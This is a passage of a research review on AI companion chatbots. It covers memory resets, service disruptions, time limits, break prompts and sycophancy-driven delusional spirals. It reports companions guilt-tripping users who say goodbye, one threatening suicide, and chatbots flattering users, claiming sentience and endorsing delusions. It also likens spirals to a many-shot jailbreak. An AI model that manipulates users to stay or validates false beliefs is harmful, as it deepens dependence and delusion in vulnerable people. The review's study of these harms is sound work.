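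Forgetting did make some people more guarded. Three said they shared less afterwards, including one who concluded that the chatbot was "just the ones and zeros". Two others said they were as open as before or more so. Danisan looked for frequent users who had already experienced memory lapses, so the sample probably leaves out people who gave up on their chatbot because it forgot them. The interviews therefore show that some bonds can survive forgetting, but they can't be used to estimate how often forgetting prevents bonds from forming.

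Having to remind a chatbot of past conversations might even strengthen attachment, because someone who writes a summary of the relationship every evening thinks about it a lot and puts more effort into it. Nobody seems to have tested this, but it is a reason not to assume that a relationship is weaker because it takes more work.

Companies can also profit from a chatbot's forgetting. Danisan reports that Character.AI's paid version holds about 5,000 tokens of conversation, instead of the free version's 3,000, so users who are tired of repeating themselves have a reason to subscribe. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* lists memory limits and subscriptions among the ways emotional attachment can turn into economic dependence. A rolling window that companies adopted for technical or commercial reasons should not count as a safeguard just because it makes a chatbot forget.

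### Letting users decide what to keep

Users tend to ask for control over memory rather than less of it. In *Customizing Emotional Support*, Zheng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave 22 lonely people a tool for building their own chatbots. After about a week of use, participants proposed new features, including adjustable memory settings.

Guo and colleagues' interviews with companion users suggest that a single on-off switch for memory may be too crude. Users enjoyed it when a companion followed up on a shared activity, for instance by asking whether a batch of jasmine had dried yet. But one user was happily singing karaoke, two days after feeling low, when the companion asked "are you okay?" Another companion kept bringing up details of a painful experience when its user was trying to move on. Guo and colleagues therefore treat keeping a fact, using it in a particular situation and mentioning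 it as separate permissions. For example, a user might want a companion to avoid jokes about hospitals but never mention the reason.

*The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (Kwesi, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 354 Americans who turned to chatbots for emotional support at least monthly. They rated how various controls would change their willingness to use a chatbot, and strongly favoured being able to delete conversations. The odds of a higher rating were about 60% lower for a switch that turned memory on and off than for deletion, which does not mean that people would rather have no switch. One participant liked that the switch would keep secrets safe, but said they would "not be developing a relationship with the chatbot if it couldn't recall past conversations".

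For that person, turning memory off might well prevent attachment. But the people most at risk of dependence are probably the least likely to turn it off, because they want the relationship. Control over memory might also make people confide more. Kwesi and colleagues cite research on a "control paradox", in which giving people more control over their data leads them to take more risks in disclosing it. One of their participants loved the idea of an unsaved chat as a place to "scream into the void". These controls are worth having for privacy, but it is doubtful that they would protect people who want the bond.

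### What a forgetful chatbot cannot do

When a chatbot forgets past conversations, someone who uses it for support may have to explain their divorce again before they can talk about today's phone call with their ex-husband. One of Danisan's interviewees found forgetting most upsetting when they wanted advice "like a therapy session". A participant in Kwesi's study thought that a chatbot that remembered their feelings about other people could help them see patterns. These benefits are plausible, but Kirk's trial found that a month of memory did not improve emotional or social health. The benefits may therefore be smaller than users expect, at least for people who did not come looking for support.

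More seriously, a chatbot that forgets may miss signs of danger. Kwesi and colleagues cite an OpenAI estimate that more than a million people a week have ChatGPT conversations containing explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Someone who talks about suicide on Monday might say on Thursday that they have been giving their things away. A chatbot with no memory of Monday's conversation could mistake this for decluttering and congratulate them.

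New York's coming law seems to create this problem for children, because its twelve-hour limit covers information about health and well-being. An operator could try to avoid it by keeping a separate safety record, used only to make the chatbot quicker to refer a child to crisis services. It is unclear whether the law allows this, since it restricts using such information as well as storing it. Legislators could resolve this by explicitly exempting signs of suicide risk. The exemption would weaken the protection against attachment only slightly, because the chatbot could respond more carefully without making the child feel remembered.

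## What happens when memory or a companion is taken from attached users?

New York's memory limit will also apply to children who already have a companion, and will disrupt that companion for those who are attached to it. On 1 January 2027, a fourteen-year-old who has confided in the same chatbot for a year may find that it no longer brings up anything personal from earlier conversations.

No study appears to have isolated the effect of an enforced memory reset on attached users. The evidence comes from other disruptions, such as shutdowns, new models and lost features, and most of it is Reddit posts.

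### Replika in February 2023

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexual content. The company responded by removing erotic role-play for users everywhere, without telling them first. When users flirted, companions that used to flirt back now answered "let's change the subject".

*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) compared 12,793 Replika forum posts from before and after the change. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141, and positive ones from 24 to 60. Posts containing terms from a mental health list, such as "I feel alone", rose from 4 (0.13% of posts before the change) to 63 (0.65% of posts after it). The researchers found no similar swing towards negative posts in early 2022, or after a different Replika update in June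 2023.

Some of this was anger from paying customers. After the update, 321 posts mentioned refunds, about five times as many as used the mental health terms. But two of the researchers read 100 posts that their software had classified as sad. Sixty linked the sadness to changes in the user's Replika, and 40 linked it to losing their Replika altogether.

De Freitas and colleagues think users grieved because the companion no longer seemed to be the same one. They tested this by asking 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update. Users who imagined their companion turning cold and rejecting them rated their expected mourning at 50.6 on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.5 among those who imagined no change in its behaviour. In another experiment, users expected to mourn slightly more even for a companion that had become better at understanding language than for an unchanged one (21.4 against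 13.9). People may be poor at predicting their own grief, but these experiments show that the imagined update caused the difference in their answers.

A memory reset might harm attached users less than a change of personality. De Freitas and colleagues cite research in which people judged whether someone was still the same person more by moral character and personality than by memory. A companion that forgets the past year but stays affectionate could therefore seem more like itself than one that remembers everything but turns cold. However, some users grieve for the lost memories, and nobody has compared the two changes directly.

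In *Chatbot attachment issues*, Boles (2026) reports for Harvard that De Freitas and his colleagues have since analysed 54,861 posts about Replika and ChatGPT. They compared the 30 days before and after the Replika update with the same period around ChatGPT's move to GPT-5 in August 2025, which set off protests. Negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT one. Among posts expressing an attachment-related loss, about 20% of those on the Replika forum and about 15% on the ChatGPT one also used mental health terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope". OpenAI had advertised its update in advance, which may have softened the reaction, but Replika's focus on intimate relationships could explain the difference just as well.

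### Thirty disruptions compared

*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) identifies six types of disruption from 30 such cases on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026.

| What changed | Events | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The companion, character or whole service disappeared | 11 | The Soulmate app shut down |
| A different model ran the companion | 4 | Character.AI introduced PipSqueak 2 |
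| The platform removed a feature | 1 | Replika ended erotic role-play |
| Users could chat less or keep less of their history | 7 | Chai showed only the last 14 days of chats |
| The platform narrowed what conversations could cover | 5 | ChatGPT sent sensitive conversations to other models |
| One way of reaching the companion closed | 2 | SpicyChat disappeared from Apple's app store |

Safety or compliance was a reason for 15 of the 30 disruptions, commercial pressure for 11, and product development for 5. Attempts to protect users are therefore a common cause of the losses that attached users complain about.

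Do and colleagues found a clear date and enough Reddit activity for 19 of the events. They gathered about 7.1 million posts and comments from forums devoted to the platforms, covering the 90 days before each event and the 14 days after it. They used software to classify whether each post expressed anxiety, stress, depression, loneliness or suicidal thoughts, and a word list to score the language of grief for emotional intensity and positivity.

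Do and colleagues then used interrupted time-series analysis. They projected each daily figure from its earlier trend and checked whether it jumped away from that projection when the disruption began. A jump could have another cause, such as news that upset people all over the internet, so they also tracked forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa, which the disruptions should not have affected, and adjusted for changes there.

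In an average event, the odds that a post expressed anxiety immediately rose by 10.1%. The odds of suicidal expression rose by 11.5% and the odds of stress by 5.8%, and grief language intensified by 0.23 standard deviations. These changes are modest. If 1% of posts had expressed suicidal thoughts before, an 11.5% rise in the odds would bring the share to about 1.11%, or roughly one extra post in every 900. The estimate for suicidal expression is imprecise, with a 95% interval from a 1% fall to a 25% rise.

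The events behind these averages differed greatly. Do and colleagues recorded whether each disruption removed or severely restricted something that had supported the relationship, such as the companion itself or romantic conversation. They also recorded whether the platform gave users practical help with the transition, such as a way to export conversations, temporary access to the old model or mental health resources. Platforms gave such help in only eight of the 30 events.

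The table's first results column gives the immediate change in an average event. The other two columns show how much larger or smaller the change was in one kind of event than in the other. Percentages refer to odds, "SD" means standard deviations, and a dash means the researchers found no reliable effect.

| Expression on Reddit | Average event | Relationship-supporting features lost, compared with kept | No transition support, compared with some |
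|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | +10.1% | – | – |
| Stress | +5.8% | +12.3% | – |
| Suicidal thoughts | +11.5% | +45.6% | – |
| Depression | – | +9.7% | +7.7% |
| Loneliness | – | +35.2% | +49.2% |
| Intensity of grief language | +0.23 SD | +0.60 SD | – |
| Positive tone of grief language | – | +0.57 SD | −0.66 SD |

The loss of relationship-supporting features made most outcomes worse, especially suicidal expression. It was also associated with more positive grief language, perhaps because a word list could easily score a fond memory of a lost companion as positive. Similarly, De Freitas and colleagues found that posts their software classed as joyful increased after Replika's update because users were joking, reminiscing and declaring their loyalty.

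Some of the extra distress faded quickly. On the model's log-odds scale, the extra loneliness after events without support started at 0.40 and shrank by about 0.038 a day, so it would disappear in about ten days. By the same calculation, the extra depression after a loss of relationship-supporting features would last about a week and the extra stress about twelve days. Do and colleagues found no reliable decline of this kind for suicidal expression.

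### What the Reddit figures leave open

Do and colleagues measured the language of communities, which doesn't show how many people became ill. A forum's share of anxious posts can rise because its members feel worse, because the most distressed members post more, or because upset people start posting for the first time. The last two are serious possibilities because posts on the Replika forums rose from 93 a day to 374 after the 2023 update. The software may also misclassify some posts because it relies on short sequences of words. For example, it could label a post as suicidal when the user is saying that a company killed their companion.

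The averages are probably inflated because Do and colleagues included a disruption only if users had lost access to the companion altogether or there was evidence that they had reacted badly. An ordinary update that nobody minded would not be in the sample.

This selection should have a different effect on the comparison between losing and keeping relationship-supporting features, probably making the difference look smaller than it is. All eight of the milder events had to provoke complaints to qualify, whereas shutdowns qualified automatically, so the milder group looks worse than typical mild changes would. But 19 events are few for separating the effects of several factors, and companies that help users through a transition may also treat them better in other ways.

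### Chai's fourteen days

The closest case to an enforced memory reset is an experiment in which Chai, a companion app, showed users only the last 14 days of their chat history. Users objected, saying they wanted the older conversations as a record and so they could revisit and resume them.

Do and colleagues did not name the 19 events in their statistical model, so it is unclear whether Chai's limit was among them. They also did not estimate a separate effect for each type of disruption, so their results do not isolate the effect of forgetting.

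Chai's limit also differs from New York's in that Chai restricted what users could see, while New York restricts what the chatbot may use. A child in New York might still be able to reread last month's conversation about a quarrel, but the chatbot could not use it. That could hurt more than losing the record, because the child can still see what the chatbot used to remember, or it could hurt less, because the child keeps the conversations.

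### Why some endings bring closure

Users of the companion app Soulmate lost their companions when it closed in 2023, with about a week's notice and no practical help from the company. In *Deletion, departure, death*, Banks (2024) asked 58 users open-ended questions in the days before and after the closure. Most found the loss emotionally and technologically complex, and described it as a literal or metaphorical death. Users often worked through the coming loss with their companions, and most coped by saving the companion's persona to recreate it on another platform.

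A company can shut down an app for good without ending the relationship in the user's eyes. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) attributes this to many users seeing the companion as separate from the software that runs it. The researchers used an AI model to search five Reddit forums for posts about disrupted or ended relationships, and analysed about 800 posts in depth.

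Users who blamed the platform tended to think their companion was still intact, or "trapped behind the Safety Layer" as one put it, and often tried repeatedly to get it back. One kept loading archived conversations into a chatbot, knowing the companion would fail again, and wrote, "I'm addicted and I can't stop this cyclical sequence of pain". Users who believed the companion itself had changed, or had gone for good, more often looked back on the relationship and accepted the loss.

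Users who ended the relationship themselves seemed to find closure most easily. They knew why it had ended, so they had less to puzzle over. One had realised with a companion's help that they were transgender, and left to live that life offline. Another made rules not to reopen the chat, send one last message or look for a replacement character, and stressed the importance of not facing it alone.

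However, people who choose to leave can still feel bad afterward. A married man who uninstalled an app because he was spending too much time in its fictional world wrote, "Now I feel empty." People who leave may also have been less dependent to begin with or had more support, and those who return a week later may never write about it. These posts can suggest why some endings are easier, but they cannot show that giving users the choice would make an ending easier for someone who does not want one.

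An enforced memory reset has several of the features that seem to make closure difficult. Users do not choose it, and they can blame the company or the law. The companion keeps its name and manner and still answers. Poonsiriwong and colleagues call such a situation an "ambiguous loss", in which someone is neither clearly present nor clearly gone. Users can also retell the lost history, as some of Danisan's interviewees did, and this could become another cycle of attempted repairs.

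### Warning users and helping them move on

In *No Time to Say Goodbye*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) had 26 people interact with an AI companion, then ended the interaction either suddenly or after a warning. People who were warned felt less loss, and especially less sadness. The warning accounted for about a quarter of the variation in loss that other factors in the analysis did not explain.

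The benefit seemed larger for people who felt a stronger bond with the companion (a Cohen's d of −1.55, against −0.81 for the others). This would be the most useful finding for policy, but it is the least certain because the sample was so small. If the 26 people were divided evenly by bond and by warning, each of the four groups had only six or seven people. The difference of 0.74 between the two effects would have a standard error of about 0.86, so it could easily be due to chance. The participants also lost a companion from an experiment, not one they had talked to for years.

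Evidence from real disruptions is weaker on this point. Do and colleagues found no reliable immediate difference between events with adequate notice and events without it. But where notice was inadequate, the odds of depressive expression grew by an extra 1.4% a day over the following two weeks. They grouped a week's notice with several months' notice, so they could have missed a benefit that depends on having time to prepare.

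Kelly, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)*, argue that developers of mental health chatbots should plan from the start for how use will end, as therapists do with therapy. They suggest reducing access gradually, reviewing what the user has learned, and giving people at risk of suicide a longer transition and a referral to human care. This is a viewpoint article, and nobody has tested the full approach. An operator could apply the same idea to memory by shortening what the companion recalls from a year to a month and then to a week. This might let users adjust or make them go through the loss several times.

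Another option is to let users undo a change. In an experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, users who imagined a companion turning cold expected to mourn less if they could return to the old version (39.0, compared with 50.6 if they could not). Replika offered this on 24 March 2023, when it let users who had joined before February restore their original companions. Yet Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that people who believed a change was reversible were the ones who got stuck trying to reverse it. Both findings could be true if a working restore button brings relief, while hoping for a workaround keeps people searching.

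Help that makes a loss easier to bear often works by preserving the relationship, which is a problem for a measure meant to reduce dependence. A restore button cancels the measure, and exported conversations let users rebuild the companion somewhere else. Advance notice, a farewell and a referral to human support are less likely to preserve the relationship, although Soulmate's users spent part of their week of notice saving their companions. New York's operators had about two months between the governor's signature and the law's start date, which is enough time to tell children what will change and why.

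### Does the distress pass?

None of these studies followed individual users long enough to show whether they recovered. The study by Do and colleagues ended after 14 days. De Freitas and colleagues' first analysis of Replika covers less than four weeks after the update, and the newer one covers 30 days. In the first analysis, the share of negative posts stayed above its earlier level on almost every day. Recovery is also hard to see in forum posts, because people may stop posting whether they feel better or much worse.

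Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, reviewed 14 studies of dependence on AI companions and of grief after their alteration or loss. Half were qualitative, and most of the rest were one-time surveys or analyses of online posts. Their reports of anxiety, depression and withdrawal were not based on formal clinical diagnoses. After a disruption, some users gradually put more time into relationships with people, while others withdrew and went on grieving. The reviewers call for studies that follow people over time with validated questionnaires. They searched only for freely available papers and may have missed some, but none of the disruption studies described here is of this kind.

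Without such studies, users' distress is weak evidence that removing memory or a companion fails to reduce dependence. People who quit smoking often feel worse for the first few weeks, but this does not mean they are still as dependent a year later. After grieving for two weeks, one user might return to friends and need the chatbot less, while another might move to a different app and depend on it just as heavily. Their Reddit posts from those two weeks could look the same.

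Researchers could use New York's law to tell these outcomes apart. They could survey teenagers who already use companions, in New York and in a state without such a law, before 1 January 2027 and repeatedly over the following year. They would need to measure emotional dependence as well as distress, and ask whether the teenagers had moved to other apps. But the law bans eleven other kinds of feature on the same day, so the comparison could not isolate the effect of losing the chatbot's memory.

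## Do time limits and break prompts reduce dependence?

A time limit reduces the hours a user spends with a companion without changing the companion. It should cause less grief than a memory reset, but it will reduce dependence only if time spent with the companion causes dependence. The main evidence that it does is a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) followed 981 adults who were asked to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and collected more than 300,000 messages. The researchers randomly assigned people to type, speak to a neutral voice or speak to a more expressive one, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. By the end, people who had spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier, socialised less, and scored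 higher on emotional dependence and problematic use.

The first version of the paper, from March 2025, also reported that the voices had small benefits, including lower dependence. The revised version reports no significant effect of the assigned conditions. The first analysis adjusted for how long people used ChatGPT, but the voices themselves led people to talk for longer. Adjusting for something the treatment changes can create differences between groups that the treatment did not cause.

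The finding about time held up after the revision, but Fang and colleagues did not assign how long people used the chatbot. Participants chose how far to go beyond five minutes, and lonely people may have gone further. The researchers adjusted for how lonely and dependent people were at the start, which addresses part of this problem but can't account for changes during the study. Someone whose partner moves out in the second week, for example, might talk to ChatGPT more and also be lonelier by the fourth. For dependence, the starting measurement came after a week of use, when some people might already have formed a habit. Fang, quoted in MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness*, was wary of people concluding that more use necessarily does harm.

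People randomly assigned to the expressive voice averaged 6.16 minutes a day with ChatGPT, about 40% more than the 4.35 minutes averaged by those assigned to type. The revised paper found no significant difference in dependence between the two groups. This is weak evidence against the idea that time alone produces dependence, because the gap was less than two minutes a day and the voice might have had some benefit that cancelled out the extra time.

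The participants were also very different from the people time limits are meant to help. Most had never used a companion chatbot, and their average score for emotional dependence after the first week was 1.45 on a scale that starts at 1. The heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes a day, so a three-hour limit would not have affected anyone in the trial.

### Would less time with a chatbot help?

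Other studies give some evidence that chatbot use can increase loneliness. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports on an experiment by the research network CESifo that followed more than 12,000 French adults for four weeks and found that talking to a chatbot may leave people lonelier. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a year-long study of adults in four English-speaking countries, which suggests that loneliness led people to turn to chatbots for company and that this use may in turn have made them lonelier. However, Guingrich and Graziano found no effect on loneliness after three weeks of using Replika.

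If the effect runs in both directions, cutting time could interrupt the cycle, but the original loneliness would remain. How people use the freed time probably matters a great deal. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a study in which 296 new university students spent two weeks either texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend" or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely. The chatbot did no better than the journal, so a student who switched from the chatbot to a journal would probably have gained nothing. A break prompt that suggests texting someone might help more than one that only suggests stopping, but it wouldn't be enough for a user with nobody to text.

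Limits on long sessions may also target the wrong habit. In the survey by Milton and colleagues, young adults who felt dependent on chatbots used them more often than others did, and their use had grown more. Someone who opens ChatGPT forty times a day for three minutes at a time uses it for two hours, but no session is long enough to trigger a break prompt. A daily cap would apply to the two-hour total, but it would have to be quite low to limit this person's use.

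Attachment can also grow with very little use. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, participants became more distressed at the thought of separation with only five to ten minutes of use each weekday. Nobody knows whether their distress would have risen faster at three hours a day. But a cap of two or three hours leaves ample time for a bond to form, so it would most likely help by protecting sleep, schoolwork and time with friends.

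### Break prompts in ChatGPT

OpenAI presented ChatGPT's break reminders as a way of "keeping you in control of your time". Windows Report's *ChatGPT Will Now Ask You to Take Breaks in Long Conversations* reproduces an early version, in which OpenAI told users they had been chatting for a while and asked, "is this a good time for a break?" OpenAI said it would keep adjusting when and how the reminders appeared.

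OpenAI does not appear to have published data on how many people stop when they see the break prompt, how soon they return, or whether they become less dependent. According to 9to5Mac's *OpenAI updating ChatGPT to encourage healthier use* (2025), the company says it measures success by return visits rather than session length. This gives it less reason to prolong conversations, but frequent return visits are also a sign of dependence. OpenAI's measure could count it as a success if a user stopped at a prompt and returned ten minutes later.

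No published trial seems to have randomly assigned companion users to break prompts, session caps or slower replies and then measured their dependence, but researchers have begun to build such obstacles. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) collected 73 designs from 24 papers on friction in other technology, such as social media and programming courses. Most made users contribute something themselves, restricted their access or altered the system's output. The researchers then developed six for chatbots to see how people interact with them. Operators could therefore try much more than break prompts and caps. For example, a companion could ask users what they plan to do next before it answers.

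### Pop-ups and delays in other products

Gambling sites and phone apps have used prompts and limits for longer than chatbots have, and their results show roughly how much these measures change people's behaviour. The comparison is only an analogy, because a slot machine does not hold personal conversations with its users.

In 2014 Auer, Malischnig and Griffiths studied an online slot machine that showed players a pop-up after 1,000 consecutive games. Nine times as many players stopped at that point once the site introduced the message, but hardly anyone had stopped there before. In a follow-up the next year, Auer and Griffiths found that 0.67% of sessions that reached a plain message ended immediately. A fuller message, which told players that few people play for so long and that playing longer would not improve their chances, about doubled this, but only to 1.39%.

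A delay before an app opens seems to work much better. Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen (2023) studied 280 users of one sec, an app that makes people pause before opening apps they have selected, such as Instagram, and lets them back out. Users backed out 36% of the time, and by the sixth week they were trying to open those apps 37% less often than in the first.

The difference may be partly due to timing. Someone about to open an app isn't yet absorbed in it, whereas the gambler has already played 1,000 games and seems eager to continue. The break prompts in ChatGPT and the reminders in New York's law also come late in a session. The other likely reason is that people who install the one sec app already want to use their phones less. Legislators can require a companion app to pause before it opens, but that requirement wouldn't make its users want to cut back.

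A default time limit can have little effect on people who did not ask for one. In 2023, TikTok gave teenagers a default limit of 60 minutes a day, which they could pass by entering a code. Average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107, according to internal documents that NPR reported on in 2024. The documents also showed that TikTok had planned to judge the tool partly by whether media coverage of it improved public trust.

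All of these figures measure sessions, openings or minutes, and any of them could fall while emotional dependence stays the same. A user who closes a companion app after two hours instead of three, then spends the third hour lying awake missing the companion, has cut their use by a third. Someone who uses the app as much as before but starts calling a friend when upset has become less dependent, though a usage log would show no improvement. Researchers testing time limits would therefore need to ask users how they are coping as well as count their minutes.

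### When the companion asks the user to stay

In a companion app, the chatbot's response to a goodbye can also work against a break prompt. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied what happens when users say goodbye, starting with how often they do so instead of just closing the app. Farewells appeared in 11.5% of 20,810 conversations on Flourish, a wellness companion, and in 23.2% of 2,650 on the older chatbot Cleverbot. They were more common in longer conversations and appeared in more than half of the most engaged ones. Heavy users, the people a time limit is meant for, are therefore the most likely to give the companion a chance to respond.

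The researchers then audited six popular apps, including Replika, Character.AI, Chai and Flourish. They had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four messages with a companion and then say goodbye. In 37% of the 1,200 farewells they analysed, the companion replied with one of six manipulative tactics. Some replies made the user feel guilty for leaving ("You're leaving already?"), while others offered a reason to stay, such as a selfie. A few described physically holding the user back. The companions did this after a few minutes of small talk, with no earlier relationship with the user.

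In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies increased how much people engaged with the app after saying goodbye by up to 14 times compared with an ordinary farewell. The multiple is large partly because people usually do little after an ordinary goodbye. People stayed out of curiosity or anger, not enjoyment. The replies also made them more inclined to stop using the app and to speak badly of it. Guilt and curiosity can therefore lengthen a session without making the user fonder of the companion, which is another reason not to measure attachment in minutes.

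De Freitas and colleagues tested people in a controlled chat with a companion they didn't already know, so users who are attached to their companion might react differently, with tenderness instead of anger. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion when they were 18 to 25. Thirteen also shared parts of their chat histories. Their companions coaxed them to keep talking, claimed to need their care and begged for love. One companion threatened suicide when its user suggested ending the relationship. The researchers recruited partly by contacting people who had posted about their relationships online, so these interviews do not show how common such messages are.

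A user who follows a break prompt may well say goodbye first, and the companion could then undo the prompt's effect by pleading with them to stay. The prompt is an impersonal notice that appears once, while the plea comes from a character the user cares about and can refer to things they have told it. Many companion apps also earn money from advertising or subscriptions, so their operators have little reason to make the prompt more persuasive than the plea. An operator could at least stop the character from objecting when a user leaves, and New York's 2026 law will ban emotional appeals to minors. Break prompts might work better in apps that have made this change, but nobody has compared apps with and without it.

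### Limits that users cannot dismiss

A binding cap ends the conversation whatever the companion or the user writes, so it can also help people who want to stop but can't. Drexel University's *Teens Are Becoming Concerned About Their Attachment to AI Chatbots* describes a study of Reddit posts in which teenagers reported struggling to quit companion apps on their own. A prompt they can dismiss makes them decide again whether to stop, at the moment when they find that hardest.

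For such users, a limit they set in advance may be a good compromise. In a 2022 study, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song let American adults set daily limits for the phone apps they found most tempting, and this reduced their use by about 22 minutes a day, or 16%. This was a much larger reduction than TikTok's default achieved, although the people in the study were older and had volunteered for it. But someone who wants to talk to a companion all night will not choose a limit, so only an imposed one could restrain them.

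Character.AI imposed a time limit on users under 18. It told Fortune (2025) on 29 October 2025 that it would limit their open-ended chats to two hours a day, lower this limit over the following weeks and end such chats by 25 November. Teenagers could still make videos, stories and streams with the characters. The company introduced these restrictions after lawsuits and reports of teenagers who had become suicidal after prolonged use.

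The two-hour cap was well above average use. Character.AI's chief executive, Karandeep Anand, put the average at 80 minutes a day, according to The Decoder's *Character.ai keeps young people glued to their smartphones*. That average covers users of all ages, but if teenagers were similar, the typical one could have kept chatting about as much as before. The cap would have affected only the heaviest users, and someone who chatted for five hours a day would have immediately lost three.

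The gradual reduction was meant to make the ending easier. KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids* reports that a bioethics professor at UC Berkeley still feared that losing the chatbots could put some teenagers at risk of self-harm, and asked California to issue a public warning. Jones's *Teens are upset that they can't speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore* reports that many teenagers were upset. Four weeks is a short time to wind down a relationship of a year or more, and no one has compared this schedule with a slower one or an abrupt end.

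The ban also applied to teenagers who had never been dependent. The Week's *How do teens really use AI companions* (2026) points out that it ended creative and playful uses along with the worrying ones. A teenager who wrote comic scenes with a fictional detective for twenty minutes after school lost the same feature as one who stayed up until four with a virtual boyfriend. A daily cap could restrict the second teenager without affecting the first.

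It is unknown whether the ban reduced dependence. Character.AI does not appear to have published any results on teenagers' loneliness, sleep or time with friends, or on how many moved to other apps. It is also uncertain how many minors the ban reached. The company planned to estimate users' ages partly from the characters they chose to talk to, according to TechYes' *Character.AI is banning minors from AI character chats*. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported questions about the process as soon as the company announced it.

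A before-and-after comparison would be of little use, because the cap, the ban and the age checks all arrived within a month. Comparing users just above and below the age limit would be a better test. A user who turned 18 just before 25 November 2025 kept access to the chatbots, while one who turned 18 the following spring lost it for several months. The two groups should otherwise be much alike, so a difference in dependence between them would probably be due to the ban. Errors in the age estimates would make the comparison less precise but still useful. Character.AI could also count how many of the younger group came back once they turned 18. If most of them never returned, that would suggest that the bond had faded or that they had found another companion, and a short survey could establish which.

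The chance to do this may not last. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reports that Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, after families sued, saying their children had harmed themselves or died by suicide after using the platform. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company said it expected to complete a sale by the end of November or early December, and would wind the platform down if no buyer would keep it running. Character.AI's usage records are the best available evidence on how a binding limit affects young users of companion chatbots, and a court or a buyer could still require the company to preserve them for independent researchers.

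## Can a warning or a fresh conversation stop a delusional spiral?

A person can fall into a delusional spiral without being attached to the chatbot, so measures that weaken attachment may not stop it. Sycophancy warnings and fresh conversations are meant to counter the false belief itself.

### How agreement feeds on itself

In early 2025 Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, began using a chatbot for office work. Within weeks he believed that he was living in a false universe and had to unplug his mind to escape. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) recount in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* that he took more ketamine on the chatbot's advice and cut ties with his family.

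A delusional spiral can start when a user suggests a stray idea and the chatbot agrees, perhaps adding a detail. This agreement stays in the conversation, and because language models adapt to patterns in the text they receive, it makes further agreement more likely. The encouraged user then states the idea more boldly, which gives the chatbot a bolder claim to agree with.

Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, compare delusional spirals to a known attack on language models, in which someone fills a conversation with examples of forbidden behaviour until the model copies them; a deluded user may do the same by accident. They also think that spirals in their present form depend on recent technology. The original ChatGPT could take in only about 3,000 words, so it lost the start of a conversation after a handful of exchanges. Some models can now take in more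 than a million tokens, and many chatbots also have saved memory.

Asking the chatbot whether an idea is real may not help, because its earlier replies have already endorsed the idea. Allan Brooks, a Canadian who became convinced in 2025 that he had made a mathematical breakthrough with ChatGPT, asked it for a reality check more than 50 times in about three weeks, according to The New York Times, and it kept reassuring him. An answer from Google's Gemini helped to break the belief. Gemini was a different model and also lacked the weeks of earlier conversation, so it is unclear from this case which difference mattered.

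### Evidence from people who spiralled

*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* covered 119 articles, but only seven were about psychosis or delusions, and most of those were conceptual. The most detailed evidence comes from chat logs that a few people gave to researchers.

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied the logs of 19 users whose chatbot use had harmed them psychologically, one of whom had died by suicide. The logs contained 391,562 messages, mostly exchanged with GPT-4o. A language model labeled each message, and its labels matched the majority of human raters 78% of the time. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic. In 37.5% of them, the chatbot described the user or their ideas as having grand significance, and in 21.2% it presented itself as sentient. About 15.5%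 of the users' messages showed delusional thinking.

These figures don't establish that the chatbots caused the delusions, since people have long worked new technology into delusions they would have had anyway. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence of chatbot influence by estimating, from almost the same logs, how much a delusional message from either side raised the odds of later ones from the user and from the chatbot. A model in which chatbots influenced users fitted the logs much better than one in which the influence ran only from users to chatbots.

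Users' delusional messages strongly affected the chatbot's next reply, but the effect faded almost at once. The chatbot's own delusional messages affected its later ones for longer, with the effect halving after about two and a half of its replies, and they came so often that their effects accumulated. Averaged over the logs, the chatbot's earlier delusional messages roughly tripled the odds of another one (a log-odds increase of 1.09). Users' delusional messages raised the odds of one from the chatbot by about 27% (0.24), and the chatbot's raised the odds of one from the user by about 46% (0.38).

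If these estimates are right, a fresh conversation should interrupt the strongest influence, because it removes the chatbot's earlier messages. But the estimates rest on timing alone. When a conversation stays on one topic for an hour, delusional replies will cluster whether or not each one helps to cause the next. Mehta and colleagues note that the experiment needed to settle this would be unethical, because it would involve drawing people into delusions.

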